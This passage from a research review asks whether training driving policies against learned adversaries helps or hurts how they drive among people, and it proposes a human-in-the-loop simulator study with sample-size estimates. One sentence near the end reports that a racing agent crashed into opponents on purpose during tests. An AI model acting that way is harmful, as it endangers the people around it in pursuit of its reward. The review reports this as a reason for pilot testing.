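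A policy trained against an adversary can still learn driving conventions. The attacker can't teach them, because it doesn't follow any, but the policy can learn them from another part of its training. Waabi's asymmetric self-play combined a teacher with an imitation term, and in both ordinary and dangerous traffic its students crashed less than those trained without a teacher. A more conclusive experiment would add a learned adversary to data-regularised self-play at the 20-billion-step scale, hold the amount of human data fixed, and measure speed and at-fault collisions among ordinary drivers. At that scale, even a small loss of progress should show up.

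## Tests with people at the wheel

Neither replayed cars nor IDM cars can show how people respond to a trained policy. The most direct test of adversarial training would be to have people drive alongside the trained policy in a simulator or on a test track and record what both do.

Searches of arXiv and PubMed, along with some general web searches, found no experiment that tested policies trained against learned adversarial traffic among human drivers. The searches did not cover news reports and looked for road trials only on arXiv, so they may have missed one. A company could also have tested such a policy with safety drivers and published nothing. A University of Tartu team aims to deploy the policies from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* on real streets, but it trained them without an adversary and has tested them only in simulators.

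What follows is therefore indirect evidence. Each study lacks the adversarially trained driver, the people or the traffic.

### Adversaries on a model road and on video

In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) transferred adversarially trained policies from simulation to physical cars in a scaled-down city at the University of Delaware. The cars had learned to cross a roundabout together while an adversary distorted their observations and controls. The policy had shorter travel times than a human-driving baseline and policies trained without an adversary. It also transferred to the physical cars considerably better than policies trained with random noise. The CAT experiments had no such control for the effect of variety in training.

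This counts against the idea that adversarial training always reduces progress. But the adversary never moved another road user, and the cars had to coordinate only with one another, so they could rely on conventions that human drivers don't share.

*CtRL-Sim* (2024) introduces a reactive traffic model and compares its adversaries with CAT's. Twenty-four volunteers watched 271 pairs of videos that started from the same conditions and differed only in which method steered the attacking car. They judged CtRL-Sim's attacker more plausible 54 more times than CAT's, a margin of over three standard errors if the votes were independent. People can apparently tell that CAT's attacks are less natural than they could be, which fits the complaint that training on such attacks teaches policies the wrong lessons. But the volunteers did not see how a policy drives after training on either method's attacks.

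*A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (2020) includes a demonstration in which a person takes the place of the policy under attack, driving in the CARLA simulator while another car reacts to their movements and provokes near-collisions. Running CAT's attacks this way would show which of them a competent human can survive. Mei and colleagues had to estimate that with a rule-based expert that knows every car's future path.

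### Merging with an automated car

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested 20 people in pairs in virtual reality. In each trial, a participant joined a highway from a slip road or held their lane while another car joined. In half of each person's 40 trials, their partner drove the other car. In the other half, a program drove it, choosing its manoeuvres by predicting how a human would respond. The program had not been trained against an adversary. The researchers told participants that their partner would always drive the other car.

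Three collisions happened between people and 11 between a person and the program. The paper counts 400 trials of each kind, but two participants shared every trial between people, so those 400 probably represent 200 separate encounters. The collision rates would then be 1.5% between people and 2.75% with the program. Scarì and colleagues report no significant difference, which is unsurprising because detecting a true gap of that size would take about 2,100 encounters of each kind.

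However, participants spent significantly more time looking at the automated car, and they reported feeling safe less often by the end of the merge. The cars had different colours, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One wrote that the green car, which was automated, didn't seem to know whether to accelerate or stop.

Of those 13, seven said they had become more cautious around the odd cars and five said they had taken the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. A car's low collision rate can therefore be due as much to the care of the people around it as to its own driving. These participants were mostly students and researchers at Delft University of Technology who already knew about automated vehicles, so other drivers might adapt less quickly.

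*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses the drawbacks of excessive caution more directly. It compares a driving model that learned from human driving data and responds to what the other driver does with one that always tries to yield and one that never does. People had less stress, less hesitation and better experiences when they encountered the responsive model.

The car that always yields behaves like the policy in the merging example that always waits. If people find it stressful, caution has a drawback that crash rates don't measure. But always yielding is more extreme than the CAT-trained policy's loss of speed in the SAGE experiments.

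### Learned partners in a cooperative game

Researchers have tested learned partners with people more often in games than in cars. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. They often get in each other's way, so they have to coordinate who goes first or which way round to walk.

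One agent learned by self-play and another by population-based training, in which a group of agents learn by playing with one another. A third trained with a model that imitated human players. The team had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. It built this model from half of them and a second human model from the other half. The self-play agent scored very well with copies of itself but far worse with the second model.

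The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It clearly outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

The gap was smaller with real people than with the model. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and adapted, which the model could not do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone walking in one direction and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. The score counts only soups, so it does not show who adapted.

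Replay tests of driving policies miss this kind of adaptation, so they may exaggerate the crashes that an unfamiliar convention causes.

Carroll and colleagues note that the human model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so practising with it may have prepared the agent for a wider variety of situations. They think this is unlikely to explain their result, partly because population-based training should also add variety and did not help. Later work in the same kitchen game suggests conventions as an explanation. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the convention learned by self-play worked in only half of the situations where the right move depended on a convention.

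#### An adversary that has to cooperate

Only one of these game studies tests adversarial training with live people. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, introduced a method called GOAT, also in Overcooked. An adversary whose aim is to lower the team's score has an easy way to do it, which is to sabotage the game. GOAT limits the adversary in two ways. It can only choose among partners produced by a generative model, which learned from cooperative play and stays frozen. And it maximises regret, in a version for two partners,

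$$\text{Regret} = V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C)$$

where V(π_P, π_P) is the score the partner gets with a copy of itself and V(π_P, π_C) is its score with the agent in training. A partner that plays badly with everyone has little regret, much like an unsolvable scene.

The junction game with two priority rules shows the effect on driving. Suppose the policy lets the car from the right go first, and each score is the average payoff of the two drivers. A driver who follows the opposite rule scores 7 with a copy of himself and −48 with the policy, so the regret is 55. A driver who always goes scores −100 with a copy and −46.5 with the policy, so the regret is −53.5. For an adversary that seeks only the lowest score, the two drivers would be almost equally useful. An adversary that maximises regret would choose the driver who follows the opposite rule over the one who always goes.

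Forty people recruited online each played six rounds, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. In the harder kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the best earlier method. In the other kitchen, their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

GAMMA also trains with partners from a generative model but draws them at random. The adversary is the main difference between GAMMA and GOAT, so the 38% is probably not just a benefit of variety. Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a version that used the frozen model but whose adversary minimised the score instead of maximising regret. It did worse than GOAT, and its adversary mostly chose unproductive partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. That version was not among the six agents that people played with.

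This is the best available evidence that training against an adversary can make a policy work better with people, provided the adversary must remain worth cooperating with. CAT's attacker doesn't meet that condition. The evidence is still weak support for any claim about traffic, because poor coordination in Overcooked only means fewer soups, while a clumsy merge can injure someone.

### The missing experiment

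Three policies would be enough to separate the main explanations. The replay policy trains on recorded traffic. The adversarial policy trains on the same recordings with a learned adversary. The regularised policy also faces that adversary, but its loss includes a term that keeps its driving close to human driving, as in Waabi's asymmetric self-play. Comparing the first two policies measures how much the adversary improves or worsens driving, and comparing the last two measures how much of any decline the added term reverses.

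All three policies need the same learning algorithm and amount of training, and they need to drive reasonably well. The MetaDrive policies in SEAL's experiments would be unsuitable, because even the one trained without an adversary failed in about half of ordinary scenes. People would notice within minutes, and the study would mostly measure bad driving. Each method also needs several training runs. Chaudhary and colleagues drew the agent for each round at random from five runs, and that would work here too.

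Simulators already exist in which people and driving programs can share the road. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) describes networked driving simulators in which a person or a program can drive each car. In *Traffic simulation with human in the loop*, a person in a high-end simulator drives through a roundabout among cars controlled by a reinforcement learning policy.

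Participants would meet every policy, in random order, at the same merges, unprotected left turns and unmarked junctions, with the same starting gaps and speeds. Scarì and colleagues fixed the speeds by keeping cars on cruise control until the merging lane began. Each policy should drive the merging car in some encounters and the car on the main road in others, because it could hesitate when merging and fail to make room when on the main road. Some encounters should be with another participant, to show how people handle the same situations with each other.

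Participants should not know which cars are automated. In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), drivers under time pressure were significantly more willing to merge in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. Before a simulator trial with 60 participants, TRL, a British transport research organisation, also raised the concern that drivers who know that automated cars avoid risk may change how they drive around them. All cars should look alike, because the colours in the Delft study revealed which cars were automated even though nobody had explained them.

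According to *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive and moderate drivers felt significantly more comfortable following a human-driven car than an automated one. A sample of mostly careful drivers could miss this difference.

The main safety measure would be the combined rate of near misses and collisions, with the near-miss threshold fixed in advance, such as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The team would also record the delay to both cars, how hard the participant had to brake, and participants' ratings. Pilot runs are worthwhile even for a policy rewarded for considerate driving. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* reports that tests showed the company's racing agent crashing into opponents on purpose a week before its first exhibition against human drivers.

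#### How many encounters

Suppose that the replay policy has a near miss in 20% of encounters and the adversarial policy in 14%, a drop about as large as CAT's reduction in the crash rate in replayed traffic. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent encounters needed per policy is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.14 \times 0.86]}{(0.20-0.14)^2} \approx 610$$

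If each participant has 10 encounters with each policy, that requires 61 people. Each would drive 30 encounters, compared with 40 for each Delft participant. Testing all three pairs of policies, with a stricter significance level to allow for the extra comparisons, raises the requirement to about 815 encounters per policy, or 82 people.

Encounters with the same person are not fully independent. If each participant met only one policy, as in the study by Carroll and colleagues, the required number of encounters would grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the 610 encounters per policy would become about 885, and the study would require about 267 people for three policies. If every participant meets all three policies, differences in general caution between people largely cancel out of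 the comparison. Differences in how individuals react to particular policies remain, and a pilot could estimate them.

Near misses would be much rarer at ordinary junctions. If the rates were 2% and 1.4%, the study would need about 7,300 encounters per policy. A practical study would have to use difficult merges and crossings, so its safety result would apply mainly to those.

A loss of progress is far easier to detect because every encounter provides a measurement of delay. If delays vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 140 encounters per policy are enough to detect an average difference of one second. With 610, the study could detect about half a second.
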